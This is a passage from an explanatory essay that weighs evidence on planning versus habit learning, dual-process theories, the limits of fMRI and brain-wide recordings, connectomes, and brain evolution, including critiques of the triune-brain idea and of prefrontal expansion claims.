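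Peter Dayan, who helped introduce the distinction, has since helped develop an alternative to fitting models of this kind. In *The choice-wide behavioral association study* (Kastner, Yokota and colleagues, 2026), he and his coauthors warn that the best-fitting model can still be wrong and lead researchers to misinterpret what they see. Their method lists every short sequence of choices and identifies those that are more common in some groups or correlate with a trait. In data from the two-step task, one such sequence was slightly more common in people with more compulsive behavior and intrusive thoughts. The correlation was only 0.12, but the researchers found it without first having to decide whether the participants were planning.

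### More than two ingredients

Collins and Cockburn (2020), in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, argue that the problem comes from putting many separate abilities on a single scale. To plan, a person has to choose a goal, know what leads to what, search through that knowledge and act on the answer. A failure at any of these steps makes the person look model-free. If a drug lowers w, it may have weakened working memory or made people forget the goal, without strengthening any habit. A player who repeats a choice after winning and changes it after losing also matches the model-free column of the table, although this strategy only requires remembering the last round.

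The two methods also share parts, since both need ways to evaluate outcomes, recognise the current situation, and balance familiar choices against new ones. A planner can save effort by looking a few steps ahead and using stored values for everything beyond that. The chess program could do this by searching four moves deep and then looking up a score for each position it reached. Nobody could then attribute its move to just one of the two methods.

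A map can also help people learn from the past. A person who is cheated at cards may realise only later that the early wins were bait. *Retrospective model based inference guides model free credit assignment* uses this example, and reports that people's reasoning about what must have happened affects which stored value they update. In that case the learning rule is model-free, but it depends on a model to select which value to update.

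Some methods fall between the two. Momennejad and colleagues (2017) tested the successor representation, in which a learner stores predictions about which situations will follow an action, but not the action's final value. In the two-step task, this learner would store the fact that A leads to pink 70 percent of the time, combine it with the latest values, and get 0.46 for A and 0.54 for B, as the planner does. It would go wrong only if the routes changed, because its stored predictions would be out of date. In two experiments, people adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed routes, as this method predicts. The routes never change in the original two-step task, so it can't distinguish such people from full planners.

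### Why the terms don't replace the old ones

"Model-free" matches "System 1" only in part. Looking up a number takes less work than searching a map, and imagining what would follow from an action is close to the hypothetical thinking that Evans and Stanovich use to define Type 2 processing. But the equations contain no term for speed, consciousness or emotion. A person who sees rain and takes an umbrella may be using a map with a single step, which takes hardly any time. The link between planning and effort is also doubtful. In the 2023 paper on mental effort, instructions that led to more correct planning made the game less effortful, perhaps because playing a game one doesn't understand is tiring.

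The equations leave out most of what psychologists assign to System 1. Flinching from a wasp is inborn, so it doesn't depend on a learned value. Reading a billboard involves recognising words rather than choosing between rewards. People who answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball puzzle have probably never been rewarded for that answer. Collins and Cockburn point out that most reinforcement-learning methods can't judge by similarity or make up rules, though dual-process theories are largely about such things.

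The two vocabularies can describe the gym-goer's advance payment very differently. In the popular account, her System 2 used the payment to overrule System 1. In the mathematical terms, if the payment got her up on the first morning, it did so because she could foresee wasting the money, which is model-based. Paying two weeks earlier wouldn't have changed a stored, model-free value for staying in bed, which would change only after she had stayed in bed and felt the loss. Byrnes's theory fits neither label, since in his account a person imagines a plan with a learned model and then rates it with learned values.

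Habits seem a much better match for model-free learning, because the theory began with rats that kept pressing a lever, but researchers have struggled to link the two. People who do well on tests of goal-directed behavior do tend to have a higher w, the weight given to model-based learning. Strong habits are also surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory, whereas model-free learning seems to show up in the two-step task within an hour or so.

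Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig suggest a reason in *Habits without Values*. Psychologists traditionally thought of a habit as something a person does without expecting any particular benefit, but a model-free learner compares expected rewards every time. A man who drives to his old address after work a week after moving house may do so because he has taken that route a thousand times, not because he has a high stored value for it. Such a habit would grow stronger with every repetition, whether or not it was rewarded. The players in the 2011 study who kept choosing the same symbol regardless of their winnings may have shown a weak form of this habit, which the analysis counted separately from w.

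Exact definitions settle what "model-based" means, whereas psychologists still argue about "System 2", but it is unclear whether people carry out the model-based or model-free calculation, or something else that leads to the same choices. The definitions are still progress because they let researchers check their tests. Feher da Silva and Hare built an agent that only planned, but with a wrong model of the task, and showed that the usual test misclassified it. No one could do the same with a definition as loose as "fast and intuitive". But anyone hoping to copy the brain's balance between planning and stored values would not know what number to aim for, since the typical w has ranged from 0.27 to 0.79 in versions of a single game.

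## What present methods can reveal about how a brain works

Recordings from inside two monkeys' brains gave better evidence of planning than scans of people had. But data alone doesn't explain how a brain makes decisions, and researchers have struggled to find explanations even in systems simple enough for them to measure everything. Better instruments should gradually ease the shortage of data, but they may do much less for the shortage of explanations, which matters more to an engineer who wants to copy something from the brain.

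### What anyone can measure in a living person

To find out how the gym-goer's brain produced her decision to stay in bed, a researcher would ideally record single neurons in her cortex, striatum and hypothalamus, then switch some of them off and see whether she got up. Researchers can do this in mice. In people, surgeons put electrodes into the brain only for medical reasons, such as finding where epileptic seizures begin. Some patients volunteer for experiments while the electrodes are in place, and the resulting recordings are among the best data on the human brain. But surgeons place the electrodes where the illness requires, and the electrodes reach only a tiny share of the neurons.

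Electrodes on the scalp are safe and can track brain activity from one millisecond to the next. However, the skull blurs the signals, and those from deep in the brain, where Byrnes places the inborn drives, barely reach the scalp.

Researchers rely heavily on fMRI to study the brains of healthy people. When neurons become more active, they use more oxygen, and nearby blood vessels widen and usually bring more oxygen than the neurons need. Blood that has lost its oxygen slightly weakens the scanner's signal, so the signal rises when oxygen-rich blood replaces it. Researchers call this the blood-oxygenation-level-dependent (BOLD) signal.

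A functional MRI scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, often about 3 millimetres on each side. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains very roughly 30,000 neurons, so one voxel covers about 800,000. If half of them became more active and the other half less, the signal might hardly change. Blood flow also takes about five seconds to respond fully to neural activity, and in that time a person working out 17 × 24 may have finished several steps.

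### From an active region to a mental process

Reverse inference is the psychologists' term for inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region. For example, suppose a region lights up on a scan while someone refuses a slice of cake. A researcher might infer that the person was exercising self-control because earlier studies have linked that region to self-control. The inference would be certain only if the region were never active during anything else.

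In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), the psychologist Russell Poldrack calculated how strongly activity in a brain region supports the inference that a particular cognitive process is taking place. His example was Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe that textbooks associate with language. He used BrainMap, a database of published imaging experiments, to count how often the area was active.

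| | Language experiments | Other experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Broca's area active | 166 | 199 |
| Broca's area not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The area was active in 19.1 percent of the language experiments and 8.46 percent of the others. Bayes's rule turns these rates into the probability that a person was using language, given that the area was active:

P(language | active) = P(active | language) × P(language) / P(active)

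P(active) is the overall chance of activity, whether or not the person is using language. If the chance of language use was 50 percent before the scan, P(active) is 0.5 × 0.191 + 0.5 × 0.0846 = 0.138, and the chance after seeing activity is 0.0955 / 0.138, or 69 percent. If the chance was 20 percent before the scan, the same result raises it to 36 percent. Activity in the area is about 2.3 times as common in language experiments as in others, so it is weak evidence of language use, even though this is one of the best-known links between a brain region and a mental ability.

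The figures may understate how specific Broca's area is to language. People often talk to themselves silently during tasks that aren't classed as language tasks, and the database would count those experiments as "other". But this is also a reason to distrust the inference, since an experimenter can't easily tell which unplanned thoughts a task has set off.

As Poldrack explained in 2011, activity in a brain region that takes part in many mental processes is weak evidence that any particular one is occurring. For example, the anterior cingulate cortex, which Barak describes as the brain's interface between emotion and reasoning, becomes active in a wide range of demanding tasks, so activity there is poor evidence that someone's emotions and reasoning are in conflict. The scans that Evans and Stanovich cite have the same weakness. Activity in the right prefrontal cortex is evidence of deliberate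 control only to the extent that the area is inactive when people are not exercising such control.

Researchers can do better by using the whole pattern of activity rather than one region. They train a program on scans from known tasks, then test whether it can identify the task from a new scan, a method Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016) call decoding. Poldrack and Yarkoni also discuss an older complaint that psychologists invent mental constructs without asking whether they can be defined precisely, and describe attempts to build a formal list of these constructs and how they relate. Decoding needs such a list because a program trained on scans labelled "System 1" and "System 2" would learn whatever separated the two sets of tasks, which might be their difficulty or duration.

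### Seventy analyses and fifty thousand scans

Even with agreed definitions, researchers have to make many decisions to turn a raw scan into a published picture, including how to correct for head movement, smooth the image, model the blood response and set the threshold for what counts as active. The project behind *fMRI data of mixed gambles* aimed to measure how much these choices matter. The organisers scanned 108 people who were deciding whether to accept gambles with a possible gain and a possible loss. They gave the scans to 70 research teams and asked each the same nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex fell as the possible loss grew.

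*HCP Multi-Pipeline* notes that each team used a different sequence of steps. The project's main report, by Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues in 2020, found that 84 percent of the teams answered yes to the question about losses. On three other questions, about 6 percent or fewer answered yes. On the remaining five, between 21 and 37 percent did, so a reader's impression of the brain would have depended on which team published.

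These figures exaggerate the disagreement, though. *Go Figure* points out that many of the teams' full statistical maps were strongly correlated before the teams applied a threshold. If the threshold is 3.1, a team that gets 3.0 for a region reports nothing and a team that gets 3.2 reports a discovery, although their results are almost the same. The teams therefore agreed fairly well about the data but much less about the conclusions. Publishing the full maps would solve a good part of this problem, but it wouldn't show what the activity means.

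Studies that compare people with one another need thousands of participants, but a typical imaging study had about 25. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, used scans of about 50,000 people to look for links between brain features and traits such as cognitive ability. Even the strongest 1 percent of these links had correlations only a little above 0.06, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one.

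With 25 people, a true correlation of 0.06 will usually be measured as between −0.34 and 0.44. The measured correlation is statistically significant only if it is above about 0.40 or below about −0.40. A study of this size that reports a significant correlation has therefore overestimated its strength more than sixfold, and may also have got its direction wrong. Detecting a correlation of 0.06 four times out of five takes about 2,200 people, and more if the researchers test thousands of brain features at once.

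Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, replied to Marek that methods combining signals from many regions can work with fewer people. (BWAS stands for brain-wide association studies.) Better study design also helps, according to Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*. The Transmitter's *Breaking down the winner’s curse* stresses that fMRI is not the same as brain-wide association studies, and that a single participant may be enough for some fMRI experiments. For example, researchers can scan one person hundreds of times to learn how that person's brain responds to faces.

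This makes some questions about the two kinds of thinking much harder than others. A modest sample is enough to compare hurried and unhurried answers from the same people. But it may take thousands of scans to find how the brains of reflective people differ from those of impulsive people, or how the brains of sociopaths differ from everyone else's, and very few laboratories could find that many sociopaths.

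### Whether the signal follows the brain's use of oxygen

All of these studies assume that a stronger BOLD signal means more active neurons. Since December 2025, researchers have been arguing about how often this is true. The dispute turns on a simple relation:

oxygen use = blood flow × oxygen content of the blood × share of the oxygen that the tissue extracts

If oxygen use rises by 3.1 percent and blood flow by 6.5 percent, the tissue extracts a smaller share of the blood's oxygen (1.031 / 1.065, a fall of about 3 percent). The outgoing blood keeps more of its oxygen and the signal rises, as the textbooks describe. But if flow rises by only 1 percent for the same rise in oxygen use, the tissue must extract about 2 percent more from each unit of blood. The signal then falls, although the neurons are using more oxygen.

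In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (2025), Epp, Castrillón and colleagues set out to measure how common such reversals are. The standard way to measure oxygen use is positron emission tomography (PET), which requires radioactive tracers, blood samples from an artery and a particle accelerator on site. Epp and colleagues instead combined several kinds of MRI scan to estimate blood flow and oxygen extraction. Their 40 volunteers worked out the next number in sequences such as 33, 38, 48. For comparison, they also did an easy letter task, and most recalled events from their own lives.

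On average, the textbook account held where the signal rose during arithmetic. Blood flow went up by 6.5 percent and oxygen use by 3.1 percent, as in the example above. Where the signal fell, neither changed significantly. When Epp and colleagues looked at individual voxels, they found that oxygen use moved in the opposite direction to the signal in 31 percent of the voxels where the signal rose and 66 percent of those where it fell, or about 40 percent of all responding voxels. In a smaller study of ten people, with the scans matched in resolution, the figure was again 40 percent.

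In some voxels, the BOLD signal rose when people recalled their past and fell when they did arithmetic. Epp and colleagues estimate that oxygen use in these voxels rose in both tasks, by 3.5 percent for memory and 1.7 percent for arithmetic. A researcher with only the BOLD signal would have inferred that activity fell during arithmetic. Many of these voxels belong to the default mode network, a set of regions whose signal reliably drops when people turn to a demanding task. If the estimates are right, parts of this network may be more active during such tasks, even when scans seem to show them resting.

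Researchers in Hamburg, Leipzig and Berkeley then reanalysed the same data in *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty* (2026). They object that Epp and colleagues classified each voxel by the direction of its typical change in oxygen use without checking that the change was reliably different from zero. The oxygen estimates varied much more than the BOLD signal, and 77.2 percent of the voxels showed no statistically significant change in oxygen use across the group, so the data could not show whether oxygen use in those voxels matched the BOLD signal or opposed it. The researchers conclude that where the signal rises, oxygen use mostly rises too.

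A rough calculation shows how noise could produce the original result. If the oxygen readings in 77.2 percent of voxels were pure noise, about half of those voxels, or 38.6 percent of the total, would look reversed by chance. The close match with 40 percent is probably partly luck, since the two teams selected their voxels differently. Pure chance would give the same reversal rate for rising and falling signals, rather than 31 and 66 percent, but a slight upward bias in the oxygen estimates would explain that difference.

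The journal eLife published the reanalysis with two reviews, and both reviewers had reservations. One called it a direct statistical refutation of the claim that reversals are widespread, but warned against treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence. The 77.2 percent could include many voxels where oxygen use stayed the same while the BOLD signal rose, which would do little to support the textbook account. The other reviewer noted that Epp and colleagues had calculated oxygen use in a way meant to keep errors from building up. The reanalysis calculated it differently, which might explain why so few of its results were significant.

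Epp and colleagues' paper contains some evidence that noise can't easily explain. The reversed voxels extracted less oxygen at baseline, which would give them more in reserve when demand rose. Two sets of scans from other people showed small differences in the same places. Random errors shouldn't be concentrated in voxels with distinctive blood supplies, but a consistent measurement error might be. The second eLife reviewer suggested that voxels containing a lot of arterial blood could give misleading readings of both flow and extraction, and so look reversed when they weren't. Epp and colleagues had left out voxels dominated by large vessels and still found reversals in 11 to 29 percent of rising voxels and 68 to 78 percent of falling ones, but that check relied on the disputed estimates.

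The figure of 40 percent is therefore too uncertain to use, and claims that it discredits fMRI are much too strong. Rising signals look reasonably reliable when researchers average them over a region. Falling signals are more doubtful, because even the averages showed no matching drop in oxygen use. PET measurements of the same people doing the same tasks would be a better test than further analysis of these scans.

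The Transmitter reports that blood flow in the brains of awake mice reflects the animals' arousal as well as how fast local neurons are firing. A tempting wrong answer may well make people both more alert and more thoughtful, and scans that measure blood flow could fail to separate the two effects.

### Recording across a whole mouse brain

Electrodes inside a mouse's brain record neurons' electrical activity directly, so they don't rely on changes in blood flow. In the largest project of this kind, *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Angelaki, Benson and colleagues, 2025) combined recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories. The 699 probes covered 279 brain areas, mostly on one side of the brain. They picked up 621,733 units, but a unit can mix the signals of several neighbouring neurons, and only 75,708 passed the tests for a well-isolated single neuron.

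In the task, a striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a small wheel to bring it to the centre. The mouse got water for a correct turn, or a burst of noise and a short wait for a wrong one. For stretches of about 50 trials, the patch appeared on one side 80 percent of the time. On trials where the patch was invisible, the mice still chose correctly 58.7 percent of the time, because they had learned which side to expect.

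| What neural activity was related to | How widely the researchers found it |
|---|---|
| Side of the patch | A limited set of regions; 0.5 percent of neurons |
| Coming choice, left or right | More regions, including hindbrain, midbrain, thalamus and cortex; 4 percent of neurons |
| Movement | Almost everywhere |
| Reward | Across essentially the whole brain |
| Expected side | Throughout the brain, including early visual areas |

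The last row comes from a companion paper summarised in the International Brain Laboratory's *Complete brain activity map revealed for the first time* (2025). According to that release, activity related to the task accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in the neurons' firing. The rest was ongoing activity that the task didn't explain.

The number of regions that responded to the patch depended on the method. Angelaki and colleagues first tested whether a program could identify the patch's side from a region's activity, and it succeeded for 40 of the 201 regions they analysed. But a mouse that sees the patch on the left usually turns the wheel accordingly, so a region whose activity reflects only paw movements would also pass this test. When they compared trials that differed only in the patch's side, and examined neurons one by one, 19 regions remained. Another method, which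 used similar controls but pooled the neurons from all the mice, revealed differences in 104 regions. The three results are compatible because pooling makes weak signals easier to detect, but the share of analysed regions counted as responding to the stimulus ranges from about a tenth to about half.

The visual part of the thalamus, which relays signals from the eye, responded after about 34 milliseconds, and the primary visual cortex after about 42. Signals in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain followed at 100 to 120 milliseconds. This order fits the idea that information from the eye spreads towards areas that control movement, but it doesn't prove that the earlier signals cause the later ones.

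Correlation also can't show what a region contributes. A region may carry a reward signal because it uses reward to learn, because it receives input sent widely through the brain, or because the mouse is licking up its water. Experimenters have to interfere with the region's activity to tell these possibilities apart. Angelaki and colleagues point out that earlier researchers have sometimes silenced a region that seemed central to a decision and found that the animal chose much as before. Other regions may have taken over, or the silenced region may only have reflected a decision made elsewhere.

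Byrnes would expect reward signals to be widespread, since in his theory the learning parts of the brain depend on them. But almost any account of learning from reward would predict the same, so the map isn't evidence for his theory over others.

### A chip with nothing hidden

Researchers who could record every neuron, silence each in turn and trace every connection might still fail to explain how the brain works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this by applying the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran early Apple, Atari and Commodore machines. Engineers know exactly how the chip works. A simulation gave Jonas and Kording its complete wiring and the state of every transistor at every moment, and they treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its "behaviors".

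"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" copied lesion studies, which look for the effects of damage, by disabling each of a chip's 3,510 transistors in turn. The chip could still start all three video games tested when any one of 1,565 transistors was disabled, and could start none of them when any one of another 1,560 was. Each of the remaining 385 was necessary for only one or two of the games. The usual logic of lesion studies would call a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs a "Donkey Kong transistor", even though it does something much more basic, such as helping to add two numbers, that the other two games happen not to depend on.

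The other methods gave similarly misleading results. Some transistors switched in step with the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, much as a neuron in the visual cortex responds to an edge, but none of them had the function of representing brightness. A technique for finding a few broad patterns in the activity of many units did better, and detected the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. But nobody could have worked out from these results how the chip fetches, decodes and carries out an instruction, which is roughly how an engineer would explain the chip.

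Critics object that a brain is not much like a chip. Most brains can lose a neuron without visible effect because many neurons share the work, whereas one broken transistor can stop a processor. A processor is also a general-purpose machine that runs whatever program it receives, so it has no part dedicated to Donkey Kong. Brains do have some specialised parts, such as the primary visual cortex, where damage reliably causes blindness. Critics also complain that Jonas and Kording applied each method almost mechanically. A good experimenter who suspected that some transistors did addition would have tested the idea by feeding the chip simple sums.

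These are fair objections to treating the chip as a model of the brain, and the last is probably the most important. Neuroscientists have explained several circuits by starting with a guess about what the circuit is for. But the experiment still shows that even a perfectly reproducible lesion effect or correlation can suggest the wrong explanation. The chip was also easier to study than a brain in most respects, since it had no noise, no missing data and far fewer parts. Researchers who study language models have had much the same problem, even though they can inspect every connection.

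### What wiring diagrams have explained

A connectome is a map of the connections between the neurons in all or part of a brain. Since 1986, biologists have had one for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. The map helped Martin Chalfie and colleagues work out how the worm backs away from a touch. They followed the connections from the touch-sensing neurons to the ones that drive movement, killed particular cells with a laser, and saw which responses disappeared.

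However, the map doesn't show how strongly one neuron affects another, and it doesn't always show whether the effect is to excite or inhibit. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues activated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The responses often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because some neurons release chemicals that affect neurons they aren't directly connected to. Researchers therefore had to measure the worm's signals to find out how they travel, even though they had a complete diagram of its 302 neurons.

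In 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million connections. The map has been more useful than the worm's history might suggest. Philip Shiu and colleagues used its connections to build a simulation in which every neuron follows the same simple rule. When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the activity reached the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts to feed. Experiments on real flies confirmed most of the simulation's predictions about which neurons take part. But feeding is a short, largely inborn reflex, and a model with no learning and the same rule for every neuron will probably do worse on behavior that depends on the fly's mood or memory.

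Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built an artificial network from the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained the unknown strengths of its connections until it could detect motion. The network's units then responded much like the real neurons that earlier researchers had recorded. But the method worked because the researchers already had a good idea of what this part of the brain is for. In Marr's terms, they supplied the top level of explanation, the wiring diagram supplied much of the bottom one, and training helped fill in the procedure between them. Nobody could do the same for a circuit behind guilt or self-control without first specifying exactly what it computes.

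The largest detailed map of mammalian cortex with matching recordings, which the MICrONS consortium published in 2025, covers a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about one five-hundredth of its brain. The tissue contains more than 200,000 cells and about 500 million connections. Before slicing it, the researchers recorded how some 75,000 of its neurons responded while the mouse watched videos. They found that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect than their positions alone would explain, and that inhibitory neurons, which quiet other cells, form connections selectively.

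These discoveries show how the cortex is organised, but they don't reveal its learning procedure or settle the argument between Byrnes and his critics about how much of the cortex is inborn. Neurons with similar responses could connect because genes arranged it or because activity strengthened connections between cells that fired together. A map of one adult mouse would look the same either way. Comparing mice of different ages, or mice raised in light and in darkness, could separate the two explanations, but each comparison would need several more maps.

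### Looking for two systems

Damage in one place stopped the lever-pressing rats from planning, and damage in another removed their habits. Neuropsychologists call this a double dissociation and have long treated it as a strong sign of two systems. It is perhaps the best evidence that a brain has separate systems for planning and habit, but a double dissociation can also appear without separate systems. In the microprocessor, disabling one transistor stopped Donkey Kong but not Space Invaders, and disabling another did the opposite, although the chip had no system for either game.

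The rat evidence is stronger than this suggests. The experimenters damaged whole regions rather than single components, and the results fitted a theory that also predicted the effects of more training or a second food. But lesions alone show only that each kind of behavior needs something the other doesn't. The two kinds could still share most of their mechanisms, and recordings in monkeys, which found both kinds of value in the same regions, suggest that they might.

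Brain scans can help researchers choose between theories through what Henson (2006) calls forward inference. The researcher finds a case where two theories predict different patterns of activity, rather than guessing the mental process from the active region. Suppose one theory holds that hurried and careful answers come from the same process and another that they come from two. More activity in the same areas during careful answers would be consistent with a single process, but a single process would be harder to reconcile with a result in which each kind of answer engaged areas that the other did not. This method works only when the conditions differ only in the kind of thinking, and careful answers also take longer, feel harder and involve more inner speech.

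In the mouse recordings, signals about the coming choice appeared in the cortex, thalamus, midbrain and hindbrain, with some of the strongest in the hindbrain. This makes it hard to assign the decision to one layer of the popular picture, which has a planner in the cortex and an older overseer below it. However, turning a wheel towards a striped patch needs no planning and creates no conflict between motives, so the recordings don't show which regions would be involved in such a conflict. A better experiment would give an animal a reason to resist something it wanted, record from the hypothalamus and cortex together, and silence particular connections between them while the animal chose.

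Byrnes's division into learned and inborn parts is easier to check than the division into System 1 and System 2, because researchers can test whether any circuit works before the animal has had a chance to learn. This research is furthest along for smell in the fruit fly. In 2018, Michael-John Dolan and colleagues showed that the fly's learned and inborn smell pathways meet. Neurons carrying learned information from the mushroom body connect to cells in the lateral horn, and flies need those cells to act on a memory that a smell is bad. The team could show this because they knew the wiring and could switch off a few chosen cells in a living fly. Researchers have neither a complete wiring diagram of the human brain nor a safe way to switch off chosen cells in a person's hypothalamus, so for now they have to study similar circuits in other animals and argue that the findings apply to people.

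## Whether the history of the human brain can be reconstructed

A circuit in a mouse's hypothalamus is evidence about people mainly because mice and people inherited the hypothalamus from a common ancestor. *The AI Alignment Problem Has Already Been Solved* relies on history much more heavily. Checking its story of a planner that slowly earned the trust of an older brain would require knowing which parts came first, why natural selection favoured them, and what changed in the line that led to humans. Biologists know a good deal about the order in which the parts evolved, much less about what changed in the human line, and very little about why any of these changes happened.

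### The reptile, the mouse and the human

The best-known history of the brain, the "triune brain" theory, is wrong. In the 1960s and 70s, the neuroscientist Paul MacLean proposed that the brain has three layers that evolved one after another. In his account, the bottom, "reptilian" layer consisted of the brainstem and the basal ganglia, a group of deep structures that includes the striatum. The limbic system then added emotion, and the neocortex finally added language and abstract planning. MacLean considered the layers semi-independent brains, each with its own intelligence, memory and sense of time, according to Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain*.

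The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the idea. *You Do Not Have a Lizard Brain*, from the McGill Office for Science and Society, describes the popular version as a crocodile, a mouse and a human being fighting for control of the body. A Macmillan psychology textbook teaches that species kept their older brain systems and added new matter on top. The essay's "monkey brain" and cortex are a two-layer version of the same history, as is Barak's account of a neocortex that grew around the limbic system.

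Joseph Cesario, David Johnson and Heather Eisthen disputed this history in "Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside" (2020), which reached a wider audience through Salon's *No, you don't have a "lizard brain"* (2020). They argued that all vertebrates have the same basic brain regions, including one that corresponds to the cortex, and that species differ in how large and elaborate those regions are. Living reptiles also aren't our ancestors, since they and mammals descend from a common ancestor and both have evolved since then. Font confirms in *Reptiles* that reptile brains have the same major subdivisions as other vertebrate brains.

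*Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement* (Cisek, 2019) makes a more detailed case from living animals, fossils and patterns of gene activity. One of the most useful animals is the lamprey, a jawless fish whose ancestors split from ours about 520 million years ago. Its basal ganglia contain the same circuits as a mammal's, in every detail studied so far. Its pallium, the part of the forebrain that corresponds to the cortex, has a map of what the eye sees, a map of the body, and an area where electrical stimulation triggers many different movements. Cisek thinks the fine details of the wiring and chemistry point to lampreys and mammals having inherited these features from a common ancestor, though they might have evolved separately.

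| Millions of years ago | What appeared, in Cisek's reconstruction |
|---|---|
| More than 750 | Two groups of nerve cells in simple cup-shaped animals, one controlling the body's general state through hormones and the other controlling movement |
| 635–540 | A worm-like ancestor with a rudimentary hypothalamus, a hindbrain and a spinal cord, which swam away from shadows |
| About 540–520 | Paired eyes, circuits for approaching objects as well as escaping them, and a forebrain that used smell to find food |
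| 500–450 | The cerebellum |
| From about 400 | Expansion of the upper pallium in animals living on land, which later became the neocortex in mammals |

The neocortex is therefore new only as a modification of the pallium, which early vertebrates already had, just as a bat's wing is a modification of the forelimb its ancestors had. The clearest later addition in the table is the cerebellum, which no popular account describes as the part of the brain that plans.

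The essay's sequence of tool, oracle and trusted partner fits this history badly. An oracle only gives answers, but the lamprey's pallium can move the animal's body, and Cisek thinks that the earliest forebrains turned smells into movements. The forebrain also seems more likely to have been used first for finding food than for the social and strategic problems that the essay suggests. And the basal ganglia, which help choose between kinds of behavior, developed from the same outgrowth as the pallium, so they weren't an older system that determined when the animal relied on it.

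The Open University's *2.3 Evolutionary layers of the brain* partly defends MacLean. It warns against taking the three brains literally, but adds that older parts such as the limbic system seem to influence newer ones more strongly than the reverse. This may be true of the connections in a living brain, but it would be just as true if all the parts were the same age.

### Byrnes's two parts without the layers

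In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes calls the triune brain "rubbish" but admits that his own Steering Subsystem looks suspiciously like MacLean's reptilian brain. The two schemes classify some structures differently. MacLean assigned the basal ganglia to the reptilian brain and the hypothalamus to the limbic layer, while Byrnes puts most of the basal ganglia in the Learning Subsystem and the hypothalamus in the Steering Subsystem.

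His main defence is that his theory doesn't need one part to be older than the other. He thinks the earliest vertebrates already had a simple forerunner of the cortex, which learned from scratch, and a simple brainstem and hypothalamus, which steered it. Both parts then became larger and more elaborate. This answers the objection to MacLean completely, because a theory about what two parts do today can be true whichever came first.

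Byrnes also suggests that the cortex and the fruit fly's mushroom body come from the same structure in an ancestor that lived about 700 million years ago. That is harder to reconcile with Cisek's history, in which a worm-like animal that lived after the split from insects had little more than a rudimentary hypothalamus at the front of its nervous system. That animal may have had a few learning cells that later grew into the pallium, or learning centres may have evolved twice. Byrnes's account of the human brain could be right in either case.

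Byrnes cites the telencephalon's share of brain volume as 87 percent in humans, 79 percent in chimpanzees and 22 percent in frogs. These percentages make humans and chimpanzees look closer than they are. For every unit of brain volume outside the telencephalon, a human has 6.7 units inside it, a chimpanzee 3.8 and a frog 0.28.

The figures for other animals are evidence against a ranking with humans at the top. The telencephalon makes up 77 percent of the brain in some parrots, almost the same as in chimpanzees, but only 45 percent in crocodiles, which are much more closely related to parrots than mammals are. A very large telencephalon therefore probably evolved at least twice, once in birds and once in mammals, and it may well help both behave flexibly.

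But these measurements all come from living species. A frog isn't an ancestor of humans, and its brain has had as long to change as ours. The shares also can't show which part controls the other, or whether the telencephalon grew or the rest shrank. Volume is also a poor guide to the number of neurons. As brains get bigger, the neocortex gains volume faster than the cerebellum, but Scientific American's *Gorillas Agree* reports that the numbers of neurons in the two increase roughly in proportion. The human cerebellum takes up about a tenth of the brain and contains more than half of its neurons.

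### How large the prefrontal cortex should be

The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the frontal lobes, is important for planning and self-control. If the planner became much stronger in the human line, this is an obvious place to look for the change. The review *The prefrontal cortex* puts the region's share of the cortex's surface at 29 percent in humans, 17 percent in chimpanzees and 11.5 percent in rhesus monkeys.

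A larger share doesn't prove that anything unusual happened to humans, because some regions grow faster than others whenever brains get bigger. Researchers describe this with a scaling rule:

P = c × Rᵇ

In the equation P = cR^b, P is the size of the prefrontal cortex, R is the size of the rest of the brain, and c and b are constants that researchers estimate from many species. Suppose b is 1.2, and a small monkey has 10 units of prefrontal cortex and 100 of everything else. A primate with 1,000 units of everything else should then have about 158 units of prefrontal cortex. The prefrontal share rises from 9 to 14 percent although both animals follow the same rule, so human brains would be exceptional only if they departed from that rule.

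Barton and Venditti (2013), in *Human frontal lobes are not relatively large*, analysed five data sets and found that human frontal lobes, and particular regions within them, were as large as expected from the size of the rest of the brain. The frontal lobes grew quickly in the human line, but so did other areas, and some other branches of the family tree showed faster relative change.

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted neurons instead. *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) puts about 8 percent of cortical neurons in the prefrontal region, in both humans and other primates. But a human cortex has roughly 16 billion neurons and a rhesus monkey's about 1.7 billion, so humans have about 1.3 billion prefrontal neurons and rhesus monkeys about 140 million. Having nine times as many prefrontal neurons could improve planning a great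 deal, even if their share of cortical neurons never changed.

Smaers, Gómez-Robles and colleagues (2017), in *Exceptional Evolutionary Expansion of Prefrontal Cortex in Great Apes and Humans*, reached the opposite conclusion and attributed the earlier results largely to where researchers had drawn the border of the prefrontal cortex. The earlier studies had measured all the cortex in front of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, because that landmark is easy to find. But the prefrontal cortex extends further back in humans than in other primates, so this method leaves out more of it in humans.

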